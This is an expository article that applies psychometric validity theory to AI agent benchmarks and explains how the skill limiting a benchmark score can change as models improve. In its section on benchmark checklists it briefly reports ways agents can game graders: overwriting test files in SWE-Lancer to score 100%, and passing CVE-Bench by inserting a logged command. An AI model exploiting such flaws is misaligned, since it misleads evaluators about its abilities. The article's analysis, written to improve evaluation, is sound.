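# When an agent benchmark's measured construct shifts as models improve

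## What an agent benchmark score is supposed to measure

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of multi-step tasks in a working environment, with a rule for deciding whether each attempt passed. The score is the share of tasks that an AI system completes. Completing a task takes several skills at once, and the skill that limits the score can change as models improve. A rise in successive models' scores over time may therefore reflect progress in different abilities at different times, though researchers usually interpret it as growth in one ability, such as software engineering or using a computer. Psychologists and educational testers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from their theory of test validity.

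In a bug-fixing task from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problem reports in open-source Python projects, the agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code from before the bug was fixed. It searches the files, finds the fault and edits the code, and it may also run some of the project's existing tests. A script then runs tests that the agent never saw. The attempt counts as a success if the tests that the bug used to break now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Otherwise it counts as a failure, whether the agent opened the wrong file or repaired everything except one unusual case.

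Five parts produce the result. The model is the trained neural network that chooses each action. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it can take in at one time) and runs its actions. The environment is what the actions operate on, here the repository, its installed libraries and a command line. The task text describes the job. The grader, which may consist of tests, scripts or judges, determines whether the attempt passed. People tend to attribute the score to the model alone, but a change in any of the five parts can change the score. For instance, a harness that cuts long files short can omit a faulty line that the model would have recognised.

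### From a score to an ability

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, and a construct, an abstract ability that can be measured only indirectly, such as mathematical reasoning. "This agent passes 60% of these tasks with this harness" is a claim about a criterion, while "This agent is good at software engineering" is a claim about a construct. The paper gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that this system reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further beyond that result than the claim that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, so it needs more evidence. A benchmark score that doesn't support a broad claim may still support a narrow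 one, so a gap between score and construct doesn't make the score useless.

As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers use scores to decide what to train next. Both uses assume that somebody knows what the score measures.

The term "construct validity" came out of an American Psychological Association committee in the early 1950s, and two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A psychologist can't check an anxiety test against anxiety itself, the way an employer can check a hiring test against job performance, because no single observation is equivalent to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl therefore define a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance.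 The evidence for it comes from what they call a nomological network, a set of laws that tie the construct to observable things and to other constructs, and that yield predictions that can fail.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an imagined example in which test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That figure needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. Once a researcher claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible, such as that X reflects academic ambition, and further findings are needed to decide between them. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency caused by painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.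 This pattern fits a theory of anxiety but not the ambition interpretation. For a coding benchmark, the corresponding predictions might be that high scorers also fix bugs in projects outside the benchmark, and that rewording a bug report without changing its content barely affects the score.

Validity on this account is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. The square of the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose that creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on creativity's share, which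 puts the true figure between 36% and 84%. These figures apply to the people who took the tests. Weak agents may differ from one another in other ways than strong agents do, so bounds estimated on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people take the test. If many students misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score may reflect the misreading rather than weak mathematics. Lucas used this method to show that the Navy Relative Movement Test, an aptitude test, drew on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Agent benchmarks suit this method unusually well because the harness can save a trajectory, the full record of an agent's actions and observations on a task.

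### Two ways for a score to mislead

Samuel Messick widened the theory in the book chapter *Validity* (1989) and returned to it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defined validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. He applied it to the meaning of the score rather than to the test itself, because a score also depends on who responds and in what setting.

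Messick names two threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability. A benchmark of small bug repairs underrepresents software engineering if that construct includes designing a system or deciding which bug matters. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on something other than the ability, which can raise or lower them. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. The agent version is a hidden requirement, which the grader checks but the task description does not state and a solver could not reasonably infer, such as the exact wording of an error message. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a sight-reading exercise uses a piece that the musician has practised. The agent version is contamination, a model's exposure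 in training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions.

Messick also warns that realistic simulations of real work are full of contextual clues, and that whether a clue is relevant depends on what the tester means to measure. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what a test of "mathematical power" should capture, a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had written into their standards. The warning applies particularly to agent benchmarks. Skill at operating a command line should count toward the score if the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to do a programmer's job, but not if it is meant to measure reasoning about code. Nobody can separate relevant from irrelevant variation before specifying which construct the score should reflect.

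### Validity as a matter of cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that this tradition had grown too complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. On their account, validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, not the attribute's relations with other attributes.

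The dispute is partly over what "validity" means. *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, a reply to Newton's overview of validity theory, separates two senses of the word. In the first, validity is the fact that a test measures what it purports to measure. In the second, it is an evaluation of how justified an interpretation of the score is. Borsboom and colleagues use the first sense. Messick uses the second, and his evaluation includes the social consequences of using the test. There is also a substantive disagreement about whether a construct has to exist. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct is at best adopted and never shown to be correct, so a useful summary of many findings can qualify. Under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition, a test of something that does not exist measures nothing, even if its scores predict well.

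The three accounts call for different checks when a benchmark score rises. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, one checks whether the score's links to other results still hold. If high scorers used to do well on unfamiliar repositories and no longer do, the old interpretation is in doubt. On Messick's account, each new generation of models is a new population of test-takers, so the meaning of the score is again an empirical question. On the causal account, one checks what produces the differences in score now and whether the same thing produced them before.

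The causal question is the most useful of these for interpreting trends. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases, even if they depend on quite different skills. Scores rising together on two coding tests are therefore weak evidence that both tests reflect the same ability. Showing that an improvement in one particular skill changes which tasks an agent passes is much better evidence. But the causal definition requires the attribute to exist as something that varies and has effects, and it is far from clear that "software engineering ability" in an AI agent is one such thing rather than a label for a bundle of skills. Narrower skills, such as locating a fault in unfamiliar code, are easier to defend as causes. A workable position is to keep the older tradition's standard of proof, under which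 construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the stated construct, and to follow Borsboom and colleagues' advice to look for that evidence in the process that leads to a pass.

### Construct shift

The term "construct shift" comes from school testing. Luo's University of Maryland dissertation, *A Comparison of Different Methods That Deal With Construct Shift*, defines it as a change in the construct that tests intend to measure. To follow pupils' growth, testing companies place the tests for successive grades on one scale, known as a vertical scale. But the curriculum changes from grade to grade. A mathematics test may mainly reflect arithmetic in one grade and algebra in a later one, in which case a ten-point gain represents different learning in each grade.

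Some American school systems used such scales to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' progress. *Distorting Value Added* (Martineau, 2006) showed mathematically that a shifting construct distorts these estimates for most educators. Effective teachers can be rated ineffective merely because their pupils' attainment lies outside the range that the grade-level test measures well, and the model can attribute an earlier teacher's work to a later one. A shift can also be partial. *Exploring the Full-Information Bifactor Model in Vertical Scaling With Construct Shift* (Li and Lissitz, 2012) models the scores with one dimension that all grades share and further dimensions specific to each grade, so some of the growth can be on the shared dimension.

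An agent benchmark can keep the same tasks and still measure something different as models improve. Developmental psychology offers a closer parallel to this than school testing, where the test changes from grade to grade. *Studying a moving target in development* (Petersen, Choe and LeBeau, 2020) classifies change over time by whether the behaviour stays the same and whether the process underneath it does. Crying looks much alike at eight months and at eight years, but infants typically cry from hunger or because something violates their expectations, while older children typically cry because they fear harm or expect punishment. A count of crying episodes would not distinguish these causes. Ability tests can have the same problem. *Creating a Developmental Scale to Account for Heterotypic Continuity in Development* (Petersen, LeBeau and Choe, 2021) notes that scores on an oral vocabulary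 test could primarily reflect how well a child perceives speech at one age and how many words the child knows at a later one.

A construct can also stay the same while the behavior that expresses it changes, which psychologists call heterotypic continuity. Aggression and related problems tend to appear as open physical acts in small children and as covert rule-breaking in adolescents, so a researcher who wants to track them has to ask different questions at different ages. Together, the two patterns suggest that keeping a benchmark's tasks fixed is neither necessary nor sufficient for measuring the same construct.

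Construct shift in an agent benchmark is a change in which ability the score mainly reflects, between two times or two levels of performance. That ability is the bottleneck skill, the one whose improvement would raise the score most at the current level of performance. In the strict sense of the term, the bottleneck skill changes while the tasks, harness and grader stay the same.

### Four reasons a score can rise

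Suppose the best score on a coding benchmark rises from 40% to 60% in a year. The agents may have more of the ability that limited them before. If most failures at both scores come from looking in the wrong part of the code, then the newer models are better at locating faults, and the benchmark still measures the same construct. Continued improvement can still shift the construct later, because once agents locate nearly every fault, getting better at it adds little and some other skill limits the score.

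The ability behind the gains may also have changed while scores were rising. Suppose the gain from 40% to 50% came from locating faults, and the gain from 50% to 60% came from writing more careful repairs that cover cases the bug report implies but doesn't list. The two gains are the same size but reflect different abilities, even though the tasks, harness and grader haven't changed. Only this kind of change is construct shift in the strict sense. Anyone who extrapolates beyond 60% is forecasting progress in careful repair from a trend in which half the gain came from locating faults.

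Changes to the test or the harness can raise the score without any change in the model. If the maintainers of a 100-task benchmark remove ten tasks that no agent could solve, an agent with 40 passes moves from 40% to 44%, and a chart that joins the two scores shows an improvement that didn't happen. A new harness can also change what the score measures. If it adds a search tool that reliably returns the faulty file, the model no longer has to find that file, and the score depends mostly on the repair. Running the older model with the new tool would show how much of the gain comes from the tool.

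Finally, the model may have seen the answers in training. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a relevant distinction from the psychometrician Gulliksen. If coaching raises both a pupil's test score and the pupil's intellectual work in school, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of that construct. Similarly, a model that has practised on thousands of other bugs and now repairs unfamiliar ones more often has gained the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, while a model that has memorised the published repairs for the benchmark's own tasks and does no better on new bugs has not. Memorisation can also look like a construct shift. An agent that recalls the repair doesn't need to search for the fault, so its trajectories may suggest that locating faults is no longer the bottleneck, even though the agent would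 still look in the wrong file on any task it hadn't seen before.

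## How unchanged tasks come to measure a different skill

A benchmark's tasks, harness and grader can all stay the same while the bottleneck skill changes. This is largely because an agent that needs several skills to complete a task fails if any one of them fails. Its chance of passing is therefore the product of its chances of success at each skill, and improving the weakest skill usually raises the pass rate most.

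### Tasks that require every skill

Consider a bug-fixing task in which the agent has to locate the faulty code, write a repair and check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. Let p₁ be the probability of locating the fault, p₂ the probability of writing a working repair once the agent has located it, and p₃ the probability of catching any side effects after that. The probability of passing is

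P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Each probability assumes success at the steps before it, so the equation doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Psychometricians commonly relate skill to success with a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the agent's skill relative to what the task demands. When θ is zero, the agent succeeds half the time. The unit of θ is the logit, and one logit more skill multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The curve is S-shaped, with slope p(1 − p), so extra skill changes p most near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. If skill k rises slightly and the others stay where they are, the score rises at the rate P(1 − pₖ). Dividing by P gives the proportional gain:

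(1/P) × dP/dθₖ = 1 − pₖ

The weakest skill has the largest value of 1 − p, so a small improvement in it raises the score most.

Suppose an agent locates the fault with probability 0.30, writes a working repair with probability 0.70 and checks it successfully with probability 0.90. Its score is 18.9%. One logit more skill at locating raises that probability to 0.54 and the score to 33.9%. One logit more skill at writing raises the writing probability to 0.86 but the score to only 23.3%, because better repairs don't help on the 70% of tasks where the agent looks in the wrong place. If the locating probability is instead 0.95 and the other two stay at 0.70 and 0.90, the score is 59.9%, and one logit more skill at writing now raises it more than one logit more skill at locating.

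| Skill that improves by one logit | Points gained when locating is 0.30 (score 18.9%) | Points gained when locating is 0.95 (score 59.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the fault | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Writing the repair | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Checking the repair | 1.3 | 4.0 |

The bottleneck moves from locating to writing when locating reaches 0.70, at a score of 44.1%. A chart of the score doesn't show this change. If only locating keeps improving, the score levels off just below 63%, the limit set by writing and checking (0.70 × 0.90). Someone who reads the benchmark as a general measure of software engineering might conclude that progress had stalled, when the agents had only run out of locating errors to eliminate.

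Multiplying the probabilities produces a shift only if the skills improve unevenly. If all three skills improve by three logits from their starting values, their probabilities become 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 and the score reaches 87%, but locating is still the weakest. Its share of the sum of the three failure probabilities (1 − p) grows from 64% to 80%.

The latest gain can come mostly from a skill that isn't the bottleneck. For small changes, each skill contributes 1 − p times its own improvement to the proportional growth of the score. At the starting values, locating contributes 0.70 per logit and writing 0.30. If writing improves three times as fast as locating, it contributes more to the rise (0.90 against 0.70), although locating remains the bottleneck. Attributing a past gain to a skill therefore requires evidence of how much each skill improved, for instance from the share of runs that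 get through each stage.

A skill that looks almost perfect in a single step can still be the bottleneck of a long task, because the agent may use it many times. Suppose an agent has to issue 20 valid commands, gets each one right with probability 0.97 and can't recover from an error. It gets through all 20 only 54% of the time. A small rise in this skill has a proportional effect of 20 × 0.03 = 0.60, twice the 0.30 for writing at 0.70.

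### Skills that can stand in for one another

Agents often recover from errors. An agent that edits the wrong file may notice that the bug is still there and look elsewhere. If it always recognises a wrong location and gets three independent tries, its chance of locating the fault rises from 0.30 to 1 − 0.70³ = 0.66, and its score rises from 18.9% to 41.4%. The proportional effect of a small improvement in locating falls from 0.70 to 0.47, against 0.30 for writing. Recognising mistakes partly makes up for poor search, so the bottleneck is less severe. A harness that permits more retries can therefore raise the score and also change what it reflects.

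The multidimensional model that Mark Reckase developed for educational tests takes compensation much further. It adds the skills together before applying the logistic curve:

log-odds of passing = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

Here a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the task depends on each skill, and d is how easy the task is. Enough of one skill can offset any shortage of the other. A small rise in skill k raises the score at the rate aₖP(1 − P), so the relative importance of the two skills stays at a₁ to a₂ at every level of performance. The bottleneck on a single task of this kind therefore cannot move, however unevenly the skills develop.

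In a teaching module on these models, Terry Ackerman and Mark Gierl explain that the curve linking one ability to success becomes a surface when success depends on two abilities. Lines of equal success are straight and parallel on the additive surface but bend on the product surface, because an agent that locates 30% of faults can't pass more than 30% of tasks, however well it writes repairs.

An agent can pass some tasks by either of two routes, such as working out a repair or recalling it from training. It fails only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent and succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the pass probability P satisfies 1 − P = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A small rise in skill k, measured as the log-odds of pₖ, raises P at the rate (1 − P)pₖ, so improving the stronger skill raises the score more. For example, if recall works with probability 0.10 and reasoning with probability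 0.40, the score is 46%, and a small improvement in reasoning raises it four times as much as an equal improvement in recall.

The product model probably fits bug repair better than the additive model does, since well-written code in the wrong file doesn't fix anything. This can be tested, because the two models make different predictions. Under the additive model, a given improvement in writing fixes raises the log-odds of a pass by the same amount however good the agent is at locating faults. Under the product model, the increase depends on locating skill. In the worked example, it is 0.27 when locating is at 0.30 and 0.64 when locating is at 0.95.

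### The tasks that remain unsolved

As agents improve, the tasks they still fail become less representative of the benchmark. Suppose that 50 of 500 tasks have a defect, such as a hidden requirement, and that no agent ever passes them. At a score of 20%, agents fail 400 tasks, and the flawed ones account for 12.5% of the failures. At 80%, they account for half of the 100 failures, and at 88%, for 50 of the 60, or 83%. In general, if a share f of the tasks has such defects and the score is s, flawed tasks make up f/(1 − s) of the failures.

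An analysis of failures at 20% would mostly find things that agents couldn't do, and its conclusions wouldn't apply at 88%. The score also understates late progress. Between 80% and 88%, total failures fall by 40%, but failures on sound tasks fall by 80%, from 50 to 10. If later agents score above 90%, they must be passing some flawed tasks by another route, such as recalling the reference repair, and every point above 90% comes from passing flawed tasks this way.

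Selection also occurs among sound tasks, where it can make a skill look worse than it is. For example, an agent might locate the fault in 30 of 100 tasks and repair 21 of them, a 70% success rate for writing. A newer agent with the same writing skill locates 65 more faults, but these are harder to repair, and it repairs only 26 of them. Its success rate for writing is therefore 47 out of 95, or 49%. The worked example above excluded this effect by holding the writing probability at 0.70.

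### Hard tasks that need a different ability

Flawed tasks are an extreme case of a more general pattern, in which the hardest tasks require something that the easy ones do not. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are short repairs that depend only on reading error messages, and the other half are large changes that depend only on planning. Suppose also that the short repairs are three logits easier and that each new model improves equally in both skills.

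When the score is 20%, models pass 38% of the short repairs and 3% of the large changes, and a small gain in reading error messages raises the score about eight times as much as an equal gain in planning. At 80%, they pass 97% of the short repairs and 62% of the large changes, and the gain in planning raises the score about eight times as much as the gain in reading error messages. A skill affects the score most when models pass about half of the tasks that depend on it. Here the bottleneck shifts from reading error messages to planning even though the two skills improve together, which can't happen under the product model with one kind of task.

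Testers usually place such results on a single scale with an item response model, which predicts success from the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. The common two-parameter logistic model also estimates how sharply the chance of success on each task rises with ability. If success depends on two abilities, the model's single ability estimate is a blend of both. Testers often assume that the blend has fixed weights, so that a mathematics score might be 60% algebra and 40% geometry at every level.

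Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024), in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, showed that when difficult items draw on a different ability from easy ones, the weight of each ability changes along the scale. They simulated 10,000 test-takers answering 40 items, 20 for each of two abilities, and fitted the two-parameter model. They then split the resulting scale in half and estimated how much each ability contributed to each half. When the two sets of items were equally difficult, the weights were practically the same in both halves. When one set was much harder and the abilities correlated 0.8, the weight of the easy-item ability fell from 0.61 in the lower half to 0.34 in the upper half, and the other ability's weight rose by about as much. The change was slightly larger than when the abilities correlated only 0.3. A strong correlation between abilities,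 which is typical across AI models, therefore doesn't prevent this kind of shift.

The same study found the pattern in a 20-item reading test taken by more than 75,000 American kindergarten and first-grade pupils as part of a survey. The easiest items asked children to name letters, and the harder ones asked them to decode words or fill in blanks. A two-ability model separated letter knowledge from word reading, which correlated at 0.62. From the lower to the upper half of the single scale, the weight of letter knowledge fell from 0.44 to 0.16, while that of word reading rose from 0.72 to 0.92. The shift was partial because word reading had the larger coefficient in both halves, although Liao and colleagues describe letter knowledge as the heavier ability in the lower half.

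The problem also affects the scale's units. Under the two-parameter model, one unit of ability changes the log-odds of success on an item by the same amount anywhere on the scale. In the simulations, success rose faster than the model allowed on easy items at the bottom of the scale and on hard items at the top. Models with more flexible curves fitted the data better, but the scale still had a different meaning at each end.

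Psychometricians disagree about how much this matters. Carlson (2017), quoted by Liao and colleagues, argues that a single scale can follow a curved path through several abilities and still reasonably represent growth in a school subject whose emphasis changes from grade to grade, provided that pupils' abilities lie close to that path. Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Projection IRT Method for Vertical Scaling*, regard scores on such a scale as distorted. They studied a method that expresses every result in terms of one ability or one fixed blend of abilities.

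Carlson's condition is harder to meet for AI agents than for pupils who follow a common curriculum. A developer could train a model heavily on planning and neglect the reading of error messages. That model would be well off the path other models took, and a single number would not describe it accurately. Even for models that do follow the path, the curved scale only describes how far they have come, so it provides little basis for a forecast.

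### What happens when people practise

Practice studies in psychology are similar to agent benchmarking. People repeat the same task, their scores rise, and researchers ask which abilities separate good performers from poor ones at each stage. In *Changes in Factor Structure of a Complex Psychomotor Test*, Fleishman and Hempel (1954) analyzed scores from eight stages of practice on the Complex Coordination Test, which measures coordinated movement, together with scores on 18 other tests. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that explain the correlations between tests, and found nine meaningful factors. The factors behind the Complex Coordination scores changed systematically with practice. Fewer factors mattered late in practice than early, and some of the later ones were different. They later studied a reaction-time task in *The Relation Between Abilities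 and Improvement with Practice* (1955).

Fleishman concluded from this research that broad cognitive abilities determine performance at first, that perceptual and motor abilities matter more as practice continues, and that practice also brings out a new ability specific to the task. Phillip Ackerman (1989), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, largely supported the first two conclusions and rejected the third. Reanalysing data from Fleishman's studies of three simple tasks, he found that correlations with perceptual speed (quickness at comparing simple symbols) fell with practice, while correlations with speed of arm movement rose. The task-specific ability was an artefact. Putting practice scores and ability tests into the same factor analysis can create a factor that seems to emerge late even when no such ability exists, so a careless analysis can give the false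 appearance of a construct shift.

Ackerman's theory, published in 1988 and restated in the 1989 report, divides learning into three phases. Beginners have to work out what to do, so general intelligence matters most. As they turn their strategy into a fast routine, perceptual speed matters most. Once the routine becomes automatic, differences in performance depend mainly on psychomotor ability, the speed and accuracy of movement.

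Ackerman tested this on 100 students who pressed number keys in response to two-letter codes for the keys' positions. Over 810 trials, average response time fell from 1,252 to 731 milliseconds and the spread between students fell by 51%. Performance became less correlated with general ability and more correlated with psychomotor ability. Its correlations with perceptual speed were noisy but tended to rise and then fall, and they jumped after breaks, which he hadn't predicted. A second experiment gave 65 students a simulated air traffic control task with rules about weather, fuel and runways. Over three hours of practice, their average time to respond to a change in the wind fell from 16.2 to 5.1 seconds. Reasoning ability became less predictive of performance and psychomotor ability became more predictive, while the correlation with perceptual speed rose and then fell.

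The sequence depends on whether a task is consistent, meaning that the same situation always calls for the same response. If it isn't, people can't make it routine, and general ability continues to predict success. *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* makes a similar distinction for work, arguing that cognitive ability is critical while people are learning new tasks or handling unfamiliar ones, and less important once they know the job well. Many tasks have both consistent and inconsistent parts. Ackerman argues that practised people perform the consistent parts automatically, and the inconsistent parts limit their performance. The product model predicts something similar for an agent that operates its tools reliably but still has to understand each new bug.

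### Whether the task or the person changes

Fleishman argued that practice changes which abilities a task requires. In the early 1970s, Alvares and Hulin proposed instead that the requirements stay the same while practice builds up people's relevant abilities. Some people improve more than others, so a test taken before training no longer reflects their abilities afterward.

Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, collected 54 series of correlations between ability measures and later performance, over periods from eight minutes to nearly 22 years. The correlations declined over time in 44 of the series. After statistical corrections, the median drop from the first measurement of performance to the last was 0.29. In one exception, undergraduate grades predicted law school performance about equally well in all three years, although admission test scores predicted it less well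 each year.

Hulin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which Dunham tested the two explanations on a tracking task. If people's abilities change, ability tests taken after training should predict the final trials about as well as tests taken before training predict the first ones. The later tests predicted final performance better than the earlier tests did, but not as well as the earlier tests had predicted initial performance. Dunham concluded that changes in people's abilities explained part of the decline and that there was no evidence that the task's requirements had changed.

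More recent evidence supports Fleishman's view. *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks* (Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues, 2018) used up to four consecutive years of high-school students' cognitive test scores and four years of the same students' college grades. It compared old and new test scores as predictors of the same year's grades. The age of the scores made only a modest difference to how well they predicted grades, while changes over time in what determined performance had a much stronger effect. But college courses change from year to year, whereas a tracking task doesn't, so this result is weaker evidence about tasks that stay fixed.

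For fixed tasks, the product model removes some of the conflict. In the worked example, the bug-fixing task always requires locating, writing and checking, but the skill that limits the score changes because the agent does. The abilities that limit performance can therefore change while the abilities the task requires stay the same. A correlation between an ability test and performance can't show which of the two has changed.

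Correlations also depend on how much the test-takers differ. If all current agents locate faults equally well, that skill can't explain why one outscores another, even if improving at it would raise every agent's score. The bottleneck skill can therefore differ from the skill that best predicts rankings, and practice studies provide direct evidence only about the second.

Repeating Fleishman and Hempel's design with AI models would also be difficult because their subjects were many people at the same stage of practice who differed in their mix of abilities, while AI models differ mainly in overall capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large collection of language-model benchmark results and found that ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that appeared to stand in for model size. With such a factor in the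 data, a battery of reference tests would mostly separate large models from small ones.

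## Stating the claim and listing the skills each task demands

To find a construct shift, evaluators need a written statement of which ability the benchmark originally measured. They should write it before they look at any scores, because someone who has already seen that the newest models write careful repairs can easily decide that the benchmark was always about careful repair.

### Writing the claim

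The psychometrician Michael Kane developed a procedure for this, known as argument-based validation. The tester sets out the chain of inferences that leads from what test-takers did to the decision that people will base on the score, along with the assumptions behind each inference. The tester then looks for evidence, starting with the assumptions most likely to fail. For a coding benchmark, the chain might look like this:

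| Inference | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's repair to a pass or a fail | The tests accept correct repairs and reject wrong ones | A test that requires an error message the bug report never mentions |
| From these tasks to similar ones | The tasks are a fair sample, and the model hasn't seen the answers | Contamination |
| From success on such tasks to an ability | Failures mostly reflect a lack of the stated ability | A different skill becomes the bottleneck |
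| From the ability to a decision | The ability matters for the job in question | The job is mostly about designing new features |

Construct shift invalidates the third inference but can leave the first two valid. The grader may still score every attempt correctly, and the tasks may still be a fair sample of bug reports, so checking the grading or the sampling won't reveal the problem.

A claim for this benchmark could be that, when models score between 20% and 70% with a particular harness, differences in their scores mainly reflect how well they find and repair faults in Python projects when given a bug report. The intended use is to help a team choose a model for repairing reported bugs in similar projects. The claim excludes designing software and deciding which bugs matter, and it assumes that models have little trouble operating the command line. Claiming that the benchmark measures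 software engineering ability would be worse, because that claim specifies no score range or use and hardly any result could contradict it.

The limits of 20% and 70% are initial guesses. The lower limit is there because very weak agents may fail by issuing invalid commands, and the upper limit because defective tasks can account for most failures near the top of the scale. A claim that the benchmark measures "locating and repairing faults" remains true if the bottleneck moves from locating to repairing, so it should list the two skills separately and state which one the evaluator expects to limit the score.

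### How often designers do this

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for evidence of construct validity. The review started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark was for, how its designers chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are approximate.

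Most of the reviewed papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 61% of the benchmarks targeted an ability that combines several others. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, included recognising what a user intends and producing structured output. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 35% compared the benchmark with others that target similar abilities, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the most widely quoted.

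Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Designers should define the target ability, measure only that ability, sample tasks representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's construct validity. The most useful items for construct shift are measuring the parts of a composite ability separately and checking whether failures come from something other than the target ability. For example, if a task requires a strict output format, designers can test that skill on its own and allow retries. But none of the checklists includes stating the range of scores over which a claim should hold, so a benchmark could satisfy every item at release and become misleading as models improve.

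The review also examines GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose designers attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much each contributes, possibly by rating how much of each skill every problem demands.

### Whether passing depends on the stated ability

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for an agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt solved the task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers these two conditions and the reporting of results. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity and all ten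 had gaps in their reporting.

Some of the flaws had large effects on scores:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Doing nothing counts as success on deliberately impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
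| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Test inputs vary in their values but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| WebArena, web tasks | Lenient text matching and an AI judge that nobody had validated | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. For one type of attack, its grader looked only for a delay command in the database's log, so agents could pass by inserting the command anywhere, whether or not it ran. This had inflated scores by 32.5 points.

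Errors like these affect weak and strong agents differently, so they can distort a trend as well as a single score. Suppose an agent solves 20% of τ-bench's possible airline requests and leaves the booking alone in half of the impossible ones. It scores about 31%, less than an agent that does nothing, even though it is more capable. At that level, the score depends more on restraint than on skill at handling bookings.

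A benchmark can pass the checklist and still undergo a construct shift. The definition of task validity refers to a single target capability, whereas an agent task usually takes several skills. The definition can still hold if the target covers all of those skills, as "the ability to fix reported bugs" does. But then a benchmark can meet both conditions at every score while the limiting skill changes. Detecting that change requires information about which skills each task demands.

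### Rating the demands of each task

A demand profile is a rating of how much of each listed ability a task requires. The most developed method for producing one is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

ADeLe has 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, locating particular elements in a stream of information and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of broad fields, such as the natural sciences. The other two record factors that can make a task harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books, exams or online. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten simple additions that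 all have to be right, for example, are harder than one but don't require better arithmetic. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes its levels and gives three example tasks for each level. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample and then settled on consensus ratings. The agreement index they used is 1 when raters agree exactly and about 0 when their ratings differ as much as random ones would. Averaged across the scales, agreement was 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus.

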